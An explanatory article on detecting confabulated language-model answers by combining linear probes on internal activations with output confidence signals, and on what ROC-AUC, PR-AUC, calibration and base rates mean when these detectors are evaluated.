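# Detecting confabulated answers by combining activation probes with output confidence, and measuring the detectors with ROC-AUC

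## What the detector reads: internal vectors and confidence signals

Large language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and their false statements are as fluent as their true ones. Confabulation detectors estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, usually without looking anything up. One family of detectors uses both the model's internal vectors and its output. A small classifier, called a probe, processes the vectors that the model computes while it handles a question. The detector combines the probe's result with signs of confidence from the output, such as the probabilities of the chosen tokens or a percentage the model generates when asked how confident it is. The result is a risk score, which should be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. Researchers mostly grade these detectors by the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC or AUROC), which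 is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a random correct one. A probe needs access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. One question asked who directed the 1993 film *Three Colors: Blue*. The model named Jean-Pierre Jeunet, but the director was Krzysztof Kieślowski. The wording of the answer showed no sign of the mistake, and its token probabilities averaged about 0.96, compared with about 0.90 for the model's correct answers and 0.86 for its incorrect ones. A filter that relied on token probabilities would have ranked this answer above a typical correct one.

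### What counts as a confabulated answer

The Jeunet reply is a confabulated answer, a wrong answer that the model presents as fact. Many papers use the term "hallucination" for this.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define a confabulation more narrowly, as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, despite identical instructions. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained a misconception, as well as systematic failures of reasoning and falsehoods in pursuit of a reward. The narrow definition is still in use, for instance in *Soft-Community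 Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*.

The choice of definition matters for detection. A method that asks the same question ten times and looks for disagreement can only catch answers that vary. A wrong answer that recurs in every sample falls outside the narrow definition but within the broad one, and it misleads a reader who relies on it just as much. Kazei always took the most probable next token, which yields the same text on every run, so the experiment doesn't show whether Jeunet would have recurred under resampling.

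### Where the labels come from

A probe learns from labeled examples, so someone has to mark a few hundred or a few thousand answers as right or wrong before training starts. Researchers usually start with a benchmark that has reference answers, and the easiest way to grade against it is to compare strings. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, graded trivia answers this way, and put ten worked examples in each prompt largely to keep the answers in a format that the comparison could handle. But an exact match can reject a correct answer, such as "Kieślowski" when the answer key has "Kieslowski".

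Looser rules count overlapping words. Farquhar and colleagues accept a short answer if its word-overlap score (F1) with the reference exceeds 0.5. For full-sentence answers, which share too few words with a short reference for this rule to work, they use GPT-4 as a judge model, asking it whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. Numerical answers can be checked mechanically. In *Confidently Wrong*, a study of questions about company filings, Wang (2026) accepts a number within 2% of the reference, after allowing for differences of scale such as percent versus decimal.

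Refusals cause a less obvious problem. A judge can usually recognise them, but the detector needs two classes, and papers disagree about how to classify refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) counts them as hallucinations. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, excludes them. *CHORD* (2026) groups them with the correct answers. Kazei's 784 answers comprised 235 correct ones, 147 refusals and 402 wrong ones. The base rate, the share of included answers labelled as confabulated, would be 70% if refusals were counted as hallucinations, 63% if they were excluded and 51% if they were grouped with the correct answers. Counting refusals as confabulations is the hardest to defend, because a model that declines to answer has not asserted anything false. The distinction is not always clear, though, since one of the refusals in Kazei's data states that there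 was no Secretary of the Treasury in January 2025.

Bad labels can also make a detector look much better than it is. *The Illusion of Progress* scored Mistral-7B's answers to real Google search queries using perplexity, a rescaled average of the token probabilities, and graded the same scores against two sets of labels. The AUROC was 0.852 with labels from ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, and 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o-mini as judge. Answer length probably explains the gap, because it affects both ROUGE and many detector scores, so the two can agree whether or not the answer is true. The gap also depends on the model; for Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, switching from ROUGE to the judge lowered perplexity's AUROC only from 0.709 to 0.700.

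Human annotators in the same study checked 200 of the Mistral answers. They found that only 40% of the answers ROUGE marked as wrong were actually wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge model marked as wrong. Each method caught about 96% of the wrong answers. The researchers chose the sample to include many cases where the two methods conflict, so neither percentage is an error rate for ordinary data, but it is clear enough that the judge model was more accurate than ROUGE.

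Random labelling mistakes have the opposite effect and pull AUROC toward 0.5, the value for guessing. Suppose 5% of the answers in each labelled class belong in the other one, independently of their risk scores. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 will then have a measured AUROC of 0.50 + (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) × 0.40 = 0.86. Noise of that size is realistic. Wang had a second model regrade 120 answers and estimates 4–6% label noise. Kazei compared the judgments of Qwen3-1.7B itself and a Gemini model with web search on all 784 answers, and they agreed on 87%.

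Even a perfect judge will mislabel answers if the answer key is wrong. An early version of Kazei's benchmark gave the muon's half-life as 2.197 microseconds, which is its mean lifetime; its half-life is about 1.52 microseconds. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that some keys list only one of several right answers, such as "physics" for Daniel Bernoulli's field. Correct answers missing from the key then count as hallucinations, and a probe can score well by learning which kinds of question have incomplete keys.

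### The residual stream and the probe

Inside a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that the model updates at every layer. In Qwen3-1.7B this vector has 2,048 numbers and passes through 28 layers, so a detector can read 29 vectors at each token position, counting the one before the first layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix and converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities are a compressed form of the information in the vectors. Seo and colleagues note that a hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, while a confidence score has one. The extra dimensions may hold evidence about correctness that the output loses, but they also hold the question's topic, its phrasing and other information that a classifier can rely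 on instead.

Someone building a probe has to decide which token to read. Kazei reads the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole question but written nothing, partly because the vector there summarises the prompt and partly because it lies one linear step from the probabilities of the first answer token. On the film question, a probe at this position has to predict failure before Jeunet's name appears, while vectors over the answer tokens also reflect the name. A probe can also read the token just after the answer, such as the marker that ends the model's turn. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so that token's vector can draw on both the question and the complete answer. *LUMOS* (2026) does something close to this, reading the final token of a question with a candidate answer appended.

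Kazei and Seo et al. both object to reading the vectors after generation has begun, because the vectors then mix the model's knowledge with the text it has already written, and a probe may end up responding to the text. This is a good objection if the aim is to find out whether a model has self-knowledge, but it matters much less for a detector that flags finished answers, which can use any evidence of error. Reading later also seems to improve detection, since in Wang's comparison a probe on the answer tokens beat one on the last prompt token by 0.06 to 0.10 AUROC for all three models on both benchmarks.

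An answer has many tokens, but a logistic regression needs one vector of fixed size, so the builder must also choose how to pool the token vectors. Wang averages the vectors over all generated tokens, and Li and colleagues use the same default. Averaging is simple and does not require finding the part of the text that carries the answer, but it dilutes the signal from that part. Wang's models write up to 400 tokens of reasoning before a single number, and Kazei cites earlier work by Orgad and colleagues which found that information about truthfulness concentrates at the exact answer tokens.

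*LUMOS* chooses which layer to read by trying every layer and keeping the one with the highest AUROC on a held-out development set. Wang fixes the layer in advance at two-thirds of the network's depth, which is layer 21 for the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. A later sweep showed that this lost little, since layer 16 would have been better for that model by only 0.013 AUROC and two-thirds was already the best depth for the other two models. Picking the best layer on the test data inflates the reported AUROC, because the highest of 29 noisy results will look a little better than chance even when no layer carries a signal.

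With these choices made, the probe itself is a short formula. Let h be the pooled vector, after rescaling each dimension to a common spread. The probe computes

r = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The weights w have one entry per dimension, b is a constant, and r lies between 0 and 1. Training sets y = 1 for a wrong answer and y = 0 for a correct one and looks for the w and b that minimise

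½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ [−yᵢ log rᵢ − (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)].

The sum penalises confident mistakes. The first term, the regularisation, penalises large weights, and a smaller C makes it count for more. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights could fit a few hundred training answers perfectly but fail to generalise to new ones. Wang uses C = 0.1 and gives both classes equal total weight. Wang also trains the probe to predict correctness, so the risk score is one minus the probe's output. Kazei keeps C at 1 but first compresses the 2,048 dimensions to 16 by principal component analysis, which retains the directions of greatest variation. Running a trained probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already computed the vectors and the probe adds only one inner product.

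Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output head to predict, from the last token of a question, the probability that the model would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They fine-tuned the entire model along with the head, so it was not a probe on a fixed network. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a separate classifier on hidden-layer activations to give the probability that a statement is true. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes that classifier as a small neural network with three hidden layers, which Azaria and Mitchell tried on five layers of each model and tested on topics absent from its training data. Farquhar and colleagues then simplified P(IK) to a logistic regression on the final hidden state and used it as a baseline.

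### Confidence signals from the output

Output-level confidence covers every signal a detector can compute from the model's output. These signals differ in the access they need and, even more, in the compute they use. Generating an answer takes roughly one forward pass (one run of the network over its input) per token, so each resampled answer uses about as much compute as the original.

In the table, a is the answer the detector scores, n is its length in tokens, and pₜ is the model's probability distribution at step t.

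| Signal | Formula | Needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token log-probability | (1/n) Σₜ log pₜ(aₜ) | Token probabilities | None |
| Minimum token log-probability | minₜ log pₜ(aₜ) | Token probabilities | None |
| Mean token entropy | −(1/n) Σₜ Σₓ pₜ(x) log pₜ(x) | Full distribution at each step | None |
| P(True) | p(True) / [p(True) + p(False)] | Token probabilities | One forward pass |
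| Verbalised confidence | Stated percentage / 100 | Text only | A few generated tokens |
| Self-consistency | Share of k resampled answers that agree with a | Text only | k generations |
| Semantic entropy | −Σ P(c) log P(c) over clusters of meaning c | Text, or text and probabilities | About ten generations, plus comparisons |

The mean log-probability of the Jeunet answer was −0.04, which corresponds to the probability of 0.96 per token mentioned earlier (e^−0.04 ≈ 0.96). Taking the mean keeps long answers from looking doubtful just because they multiply more probabilities together. Farquhar and colleagues note that this correction works in practice but has little theoretical justification. A mean can also hide the one token that matters. If nine tokens in a ten-token answer have probability 0.99 and one, the start of the surname, has 0.70, the mean log-probability is still about −0.04,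 but the minimum is −0.36. This is a reason to use the minimum, and to follow Wang in computing both the mean and the minimum over the final answer span, plus a mean over the whole text.

Entropy depends on the entire probability distribution at each step, including the tokens the model did not choose. It is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and grows as the probability spreads to other tokens. Kazei found that entropy closely tracks the log-probability, so adding it to a detector that already uses the log-probability may improve the detector little.

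P(True) comes from Kadavath and colleagues. A new prompt shows the model the question and its own proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". The prompt is long because it repeats the question, any accompanying document and the answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that, without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) usually sat close to 50% and was poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities did not match how often the answers were right. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking improved the results for short answers, but generating those samples takes much more compute.

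Verbalised confidence is the percentage or phrase with which a model describes its own certainty. Its main attraction is that it works through any chat interface. Kadavath and colleagues tried training models to state a confidence between 0% and 100% before answering, but dropped this approach after early experiments showed no major gain over the extra output head.

The remaining signals rest on resampling. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten fresh samples for the film question named Jeunet six times, Kieślowski three times and someone else once. Self-consistency for the answer "Jeunet" is 0.6. Semantic entropy needs a further step, because samples can differ in wording and still agree. Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, as judged by a language model, so that "Jeunet" and "It was directed by Jeunet" count as one meaning. The full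 method weights the clusters by the probabilities of the sampled texts. A discrete version just uses the share of samples in each cluster, which here gives

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

Ten samples that all named Jeunet would give an entropy of 0 and a self-consistency of 1. Both values indicate complete confidence, so neither signal would flag the answer even if it were wrong. Comparing the samples also adds computation. If all ten differ in meaning, clustering must check 45 pairs, each in both directions. Wang uses eight resamples only as a reference point and excludes self-consistency from the signals that are practical to compute in a deployed system.

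### Joining the two sources

The simplest way to combine the sources is to append the confidence signals to the pooled vector and train one classifier on the result. That classifier can use all the features together, but it receives only a handful of confidence values among thousands of vector entries, so their influence depends on scaling and regularisation.

Another way is to finish each score first and merge them with a small classifier:

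r = σ(α + β₁ · probe score + β₂ · output score).

The merged score has only three parameters to fit, and it is easy to see how much each source contributes. If higher values of both scores mean more risk, the output score for the film question would be the negative mean log-probability, 0.04, which is very low. The merged score can be high only if the probe's score is high and β₁ is large enough to outweigh the apparent confidence.

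A probe scores the answers it was trained on far more accurately than new ones, so fitting α and the β values on those scores makes the merging classifier give the probe too much weight. One remedy is to fit the merging classifier on answers held back from the probe's training. Stacking avoids having to set aside data for this. It splits the training answers into, say, five parts, trains the probe on four, and scores the fifth, holding out a different part each time until every answer has an out-of-fold score, meaning one from a probe that wasn't trained on it. The merging classifier is then fitted on those scores. Wang runs this procedure inside each training fold, so that the test answers stay out of both stages.

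## How ROC-AUC is computed and what 0.9 means in use

A detector gives each answer a risk score, and its operator usually flags every answer whose score reaches some threshold. A flagged answer might then get a warning or be checked by a person. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of confabulated answers that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of correct answers that it flags.

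Lowering the detector's threshold catches more confabulated answers but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve.

### Ten answers by hand

Take four confabulated answers and six correct ones, with invented risk scores from two detectors.

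| Detector | Scores of confabulated answers | Scores of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Output-only | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Combined | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.45 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |

With a threshold above 0.9, the output-only detector flags nothing, so its curve starts at (0, 0). At 0.7 it flags two confabulated answers and no correct ones, so the curve rises vertically to a true positive rate of 2/4. At 0.5 it also flags two correct answers, which moves the curve right by 2/6. At 0.4 it flags one more answer of each kind, so the curve moves diagonally. The curve then moves right at 0.3, up at 0.2 and right again at 0.1, where the detector flags everything and the curve ends at (1, 1).

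To find the area, cut it into six vertical strips, one for each correct answer and each 1/6 wide. The height of a strip is the share of confabulated answers that score higher than that correct answer. For the correct answer at 0.6, the height is 2/4. For the one at 0.4, the top of the strip slopes from 2/4 to 3/4 and averages 2.5/4, so the tie counts as half. The total is

(2 + 2 + 2.5 + 3 + 4 + 4) / (4 × 6) = 17.5 / 24 ≈ 0.73.

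The numerator is the number of pairs, out of the 24 that match a confabulated answer with a correct one, that the detector puts in the right order, which is 17.5. The combined detector gets 22 of the 24 right, for a ROC-AUC of 0.92. Its only two mistakes come from scoring one confabulated answer at 0.45, below the correct answers at 0.6 and 0.5.

In general, with n₁ confabulated answers scoring rᵢ and n₀ correct answers scoring rⱼ,

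AUROC = (1 / n₁n₀) Σᵢ Σⱼ S(rᵢ, rⱼ),

where S is 1 if rᵢ > rⱼ, ½ if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this to radiologists and pointed out that the formula is an old one, the Wilcoxon statistic for comparing two samples. It needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. In their example, a reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal, and the ratings put 89.3% of the normal–abnormal pairs in the right order, counting ties as half. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave about 91%, because a five-point scale produces many ties. Verbalised confidence can suffer in the same way if a model states 95% for most of its answers.

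### What an AUROC of 0.9 catches

An AUROC of 0.9 does not mean that a detector is right 90% of the time, or that it catches 90% of confabulated answers. To turn the area into something a user would notice, one has to assume a shape for the curve. A common choice is that the risk scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is then d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the recall at a false positive rate f is

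recall = Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(f)).

For an AUROC of 0.9, d is about 1.81. The table gives the recall at three false positive rates.

| AUROC | 10% false positives | 5% false positives | 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 37% | 24% | 8% |
| 0.80 | 46% | 32% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 57% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 85% | 75% | 50% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 misses 30% of confabulated answers when it is set to flag 10% of correct ones. To catch 90% of confabulated answers, it has to flag about 30% of correct ones. Raising the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.9 nearly doubles recall at a 10% false positive rate and more than triples it at 1%.

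Real detectors with the same AUROC can have quite different ROC curves. Suppose one detector scores 80% of confabulated answers above every correct answer but cannot distinguish the other 20% from correct ones, perhaps because they are misconceptions that the model repeats with full confidence. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and it catches about 80% of confabulated answers at a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose a second detector scores 80% of correct answers below every confabulated one but cannot distinguish the other correct answers, perhaps those on obscure topics, from confabulated ones. Its AUROC is also 0.9, but it catches only 5% of confabulated answers at the same false positive rate. The second detector catches more confabulated answers than the first only at false positive rates above about 17%.

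These two curves cross, as ROC curves often do in practice. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argues that crossing is especially likely when the classifiers are similar, and cites an earlier comparison in which a single classifier was best at every threshold on only one of ten datasets. A probe and the same probe with token probabilities added are very similar, so their curves may cross, and a higher AUROC for the combination doesn't guarantee that it is better at the threshold someone will use.

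### Base rate and precision

Each rate on the ROC curve is a share of one class, so changing the mix of confabulated and correct answers doesn't change the curve, but it does change the precision, the share of flagged answers that are confabulated. For example, the detector from the table with an AUROC of 0.9 could be run on 1,000 answers and set to flag 10% of the correct ones and 70% of the confabulated ones.

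| Base rate | Confabulated answers caught | False alarms | Precision | Wrong answers among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 210 of 300 | 70 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 70 of 100 | 90 | 44% | 3.6% |
| 2% | 14 of 20 | 98 | 13% | 0.7% |

At a base rate of 2%, seven of every eight flags are false alarms. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) gives a starker example from fraud detection. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a classifier correctly labels 99% of fraudulent transactions and 99% of legitimate ones, 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate.

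A stricter threshold increases precision but misses more confabulated answers. At a 1% false positive rate and a 2% base rate, the same detector catches 6 of the 20 confabulated answers with about 10 false alarms, so its precision rises to 38%. A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the bottom row of the table, the error rate among the answers it doesn't flag falls from 2% to 0.7%. Whether that is worth 98 false alarms depends on the consequences of each one.

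Precision tends to be higher on benchmarks than in use because researchers choose questions that models often get wrong. In Kazei's data, 63% of answers were wrong, excluding refusals. The detector above would have a precision of about 92% on that data, but a much lower one for a user whose model errs on 2% of questions.

### Calibration, thresholds and costs

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether they are accurate probabilities. A detector that gives every confabulated answer a risk of 0.51 and every correct answer 0.50 has a perfect AUROC of 1, but a reader can't treat its scores as the probability that an answer is wrong. A calibrated detector's scores match the observed error rates, so about 30% of the answers with a risk of 0.3 are wrong.

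AUROC also doesn't determine the best threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let a false alarm have a loss of c and a missed confabulation a loss of 1 − c. If an answer is wrong with probability p, flagging it has an expected loss of (1 − p)c, and letting it through has an expected loss of p(1 − c). Flagging has the lower expected loss when p is above c, so the best threshold for a calibrated detector is c. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, c is 0.1 and the user should flag any answer with at least a 10% risk of being wrong. Hanley and McNeil deliberately kept the real mix of cases and the losses from mistakes out of the area, because they thought it important to separate these from how well a method can discriminate.

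Unlike ROC-AUC, the Brier score takes calibration into account. It is the mean squared difference between the risk score and the outcome (1 for confabulated, 0 for correct). In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain how it also measures the consequences of errors. If a false alarm carries a penalty of c and a miss a penalty of 1 − c, the Brier score is twice the average penalty per answer, provided that every value of c between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the user always sets the threshold at c. They also derive a version that averages only over a plausible range of c, for users who can rule out extreme values. With the help of a language model, they reviewed 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 and found that the Brier score and similar measures were rare, while accuracy and ROC-AUC dominated.

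### Hand's objection and the replies

Hand's main complaint is about these costs, and it is more serious than the problem of crossing curves. Suppose that someone must choose a detector before knowing c. A reasonable approach is to say how likely each value of c is, work out the cost at the best threshold for each value, and take the average. Hand showed that AUROC is equivalent to such an average, but with a peculiar choice of weights. For calibrated scores, in the notation of Flores and colleagues,

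AUROC = 1 − E[R(s)] / (2π(1 − π)),

where π is the base rate, R(c) is the average cost per answer with the threshold at c, and s is the risk score of a randomly drawn answer. The weights on the possible costs are therefore the detector's own distribution of scores.

If an output-only detector's calibrated scores bunch around 0.3, its AUROC mostly reflects its performance for users who think a miss is a little over twice as bad as a false alarm. If a combined detector's scores bunch around 0.05 and 0.9, much of the weight in its AUROC falls on users who think a miss is 19 times as bad. But how bad a missed confabulation is depends on what people do with the answers, not on which detector they use. Hand likens comparing classifiers by AUROC to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights. Hand's proposed alternative, the H measure, applies one fixed distribution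 of the relative severity of misses and false alarms to every classifier.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the objection leaves the pairwise meaning of AUROC alone. The chance that a random confabulated answer outranks a random correct one is the same kind of quantity for every detector. They also defend AUROC as a measure of cost. Hand assumes that users always find the best threshold, which they consider too optimistic. If a user instead takes the score of a randomly chosen answer as the threshold, and all cost ratios are equally likely, the expected loss with both classes given equal weight is

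(1 − AUROC) / 2 + 1/4.

This expected loss falls steadily as AUROC rises, and the weights no longer depend on the detector. However, it assumes an odd model of the user, under which even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4 because the threshold is so often in the wrong place.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, concede that AUROC is coherent when the user flags a fixed share of cases, as in medical screening with limited staff, because the threshold then has to move with the detector's scores. But AUROC treats every share as equally likely, from almost none of the cases to almost all, and they doubt that this suits any real application. Flores and colleagues similarly argue that AUROC suits users with a quota of unknown size, while the Brier score suits users who decide about each answer separately.

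A team that can review only a fixed number of answers needs a good ranking, so AUROC is roughly the right measure, although the team will care most about the top of the ranking. A chatbot that adds a warning whenever the risk exceeds 20% needs calibrated scores, and AUROC is a poor guide to calibration. For the narrower question of whether internal vectors contain evidence that the output lacks, AUROC's pairwise meaning is enough, and Hand's objection is much weaker.

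### PR-AUC, partial AUC and recall at a fixed rate

Several other metrics, including PR-AUC, give more weight to the part of the ranking that people use. PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) recommends this curve when one class is rare, because readers of a ROC plot easily mistake a low false positive rate for evidence that the flags are reliable.

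A standard way to estimate PR-AUC is to average the precision at the score of each confabulated answer. For the ten answers above, this gives (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75 for the output-only detector and 0.92 for the combined detector. If every correct answer appeared ten times, the base rate would fall from 40% to about 6%. Both AUROCs would stay the same, but the PR-AUC would drop to 0.55 for the output-only detector and 0.79 for the combined one. Guessing gives a PR-AUC close to the base rate, so PR-AUC values from datasets with different base rates are not comparable.

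The choice between ROC-AUC and PR-AUC should depend on which mistakes matter. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that PR-AUC is not, as a general rule, the better measure for rare classes, although many researchers conclude that it is. Suppose a correct answer ranks just above a confabulated one, and an improved detector swaps them. ROC-AUC rises by the same amount wherever in the ranking the swap happens (1/24 in the hand example), while PR-AUC rises more if it happens near the top. PR-AUC therefore suits a reviewer who looks only at the most suspicious answers, but it is a bad choice if the worst outcome is a confabulated answer with a low risk score, however rare confabulations are.

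PR-AUC can also favour topics where confabulations are more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive, made small random changes to the scores, and kept those that most improved either ROC-AUC or PR-AUC. Selecting by ROC-AUC improved the ranking in both groups, but selecting by PR-AUC made it worse in the group with fewer positives. A developer who tunes a detector by PR-AUC could similarly improve it on obscure questions, where confabulations are common, while making it worse on everyday ones.

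Partial AUC is the area under one section of the ROC curve, such as the part with false positive rates up to 10%. Dividing it by the width of the section gives the average recall there. The two detectors with unusual curves both have an AUROC of 0.9, but their average recall in this section is 81% and 25%. Under the normal model it is about 53%, and the section contributes only 0.05 of the total area of 0.90. The rest comes from false positive rates that few users would accept. However, partial AUC depends on the chosen cut-off, which can change which detector scores higher.

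Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the easiest of these measures to explain to a user. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004), a practical review for radiologists, covers it alongside the full and partial areas. This recall is noisy at strict settings. With 450 correct answers, a false positive rate of 1% allows only four false alarms, so the threshold depends on a few unusual answers. Risk-coverage curves show how the error rate among the remaining answers falls as a system withholds the riskiest ones, and they also take the base rate into account.

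### A probe with an AUROC of 0.89

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) gives enough detail to see how a detector with a good AUROC performs in use. It studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system supplies passages and a model answers from them. The positive class is a response with at least one claim that the passages do not support, which is slightly different from a wrong answer. A separate open-weight "observer" model reads the passages, the question and the finished response. The probe is a logistic regression on the observer's middle-layer vectors, averaged over the response. Because the method does not need access to the generator's activations, it also works on closed models such as GPT-4.

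The probe was trained on 15,090 human-labelled responses and tested on 2,700 others, 450 from each of six generators. Across four observers, the AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894. Asking the same observers whether any part of the response was unsupported, and using the probability of "Yes" as the risk score, gave only 0.418 to 0.728. This is evidence that the vectors hold information missing from the observers' answers, but the comparison is uneven because the probe learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the question was a single untuned prompt. The lowest score, 0.418, is worse than chance, which suggests that the prompt failed for that observer.

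Across the test set, 34.9% of responses contained unsupported content. With the largest observer and a threshold of 0.5, the probe's F1 was 0.763. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated here on flagged answers rather than on overlapping words as in the grading rule described earlier. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the two generators where about 10% of responses contained unsupported content, F1 fell to about 0.40.

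Much of this drop follows from the lower base rate. Under the normal model, the best F1 a detector with an AUROC of 0.894 can reach is about 0.75 at a base rate of 34.9%, but only about 0.54 at 9.3%. The rest of the drop comes from weaker ranking. The AUROC was 0.811 on GPT-4's responses alone and 0.824 on GPT-3.5-turbo's, so under the normal model F1 can be at most 0.40 and 0.43, respectively. Rathmayr and colleagues treat the drop mainly as a matter of calibration and advise users with a different base rate to set their own threshold. This is sensible, but given these figures, a new threshold might not raise F1 much. The estimate is rough because real ROC curves need not follow the normal model.

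The scores are also less reliable as probabilities when the base rate differs from the overall one. Expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted risk and the observed share of bad responses, was 0.073 to 0.088 on the full test set and reached 0.121 on individual tasks.

### Pooled and within-question AUROC

The probe's AUROC was 0.894 when responses from all six generators were pooled, but the average of its six separate AUROCs was 0.857. The pooled value is higher because the generators differ in how often they go wrong, from 9.3% of responses for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B. Most pooled pairs combine responses from different generators, and a probe can rank many of these correctly just by detecting which generator wrote each response.

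A detector that can only tell hard questions from easy ones can still score well above 0.5. Suppose it scores 100 answers to easy questions, 10 of them wrong, and 100 answers to hard questions, 50 of them wrong. It gives every answer to a hard question a risk of 0.5 and every other answer 0.1. Of the 60 × 140 = 8,400 pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, it orders 4,500 correctly and 500 incorrectly, and the other 3,400 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400 = 0.74. Within each group of questions, every pair is tied and the AUROC is 0.5.

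Rathmayr and colleagues checked for one such shortcut, response length. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.664, but when they compared only responses of similar length, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of the result.

The strictest control compares only answers to the same question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, sampled four answers to each synthetic logic puzzle. A probe used the model's vectors over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether the eventual answer would be correct. (Correct answers are the positive class here, which leaves AUROC unchanged as long as a higher score means an answer is more likely to be correct.) On 1,164 questions, the probe's AUROC across questions was 0.683. A baseline that combined token log-probabilities with facts about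 the puzzle, such as the required proof length, reached 0.681, so by this measure the internal vectors appear no more predictive than that simpler information.

The result was different when Kirin compared answers to the same puzzle. In pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the probe gave the correct answer the higher score 74% of the time, against 52% for the baseline. Difficulty cannot explain this, because the puzzle is the same for both answers. But there were only 73 such pairs, from 43 questions, and the 95% interval for the probe runs from 64% to 83%. A simple classifier given only the words of the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, at 75%. On grade-school maths problems the probe reached 53%, which is compatible with chance.

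A detector that flags doubtful answers in a stream of different questions can legitimately use question difficulty, and the pooled AUROC measures its performance as long as the mix of questions stays similar. For choosing the best of several answers to one question, only the within-question AUROC is relevant. Computing it requires several sampled answers per question and questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so it can't be computed from an experiment like Kazei's, which has one answer per question.

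### Sampling error and comparisons between detectors

Any AUROC from a finite test set is an estimate. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error. With A for the AUROC,

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀) }.

Q₁ is the chance that two random confabulated answers both outrank one random correct answer, and Q₂ is the chance that one confabulated answer outranks two correct ones. Both can be counted from the data, or approximated by Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

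For an AUROC of 0.9 with 50 confabulated and 450 correct answers, the approximations give Q₁ = 0.818, Q₂ = 0.853 and a standard error of 0.030, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.96. The smaller class limits the precision. Ten times as many correct answers would reduce the standard error only to 0.029, whereas 500 answers split evenly would give 0.014. This constrains research on good models, which make few mistakes. In the grounding study, only 42 of GPT-4's 450 responses were bad, and the 95% interval for the best detector on those responses was 0.807 to 0.930.

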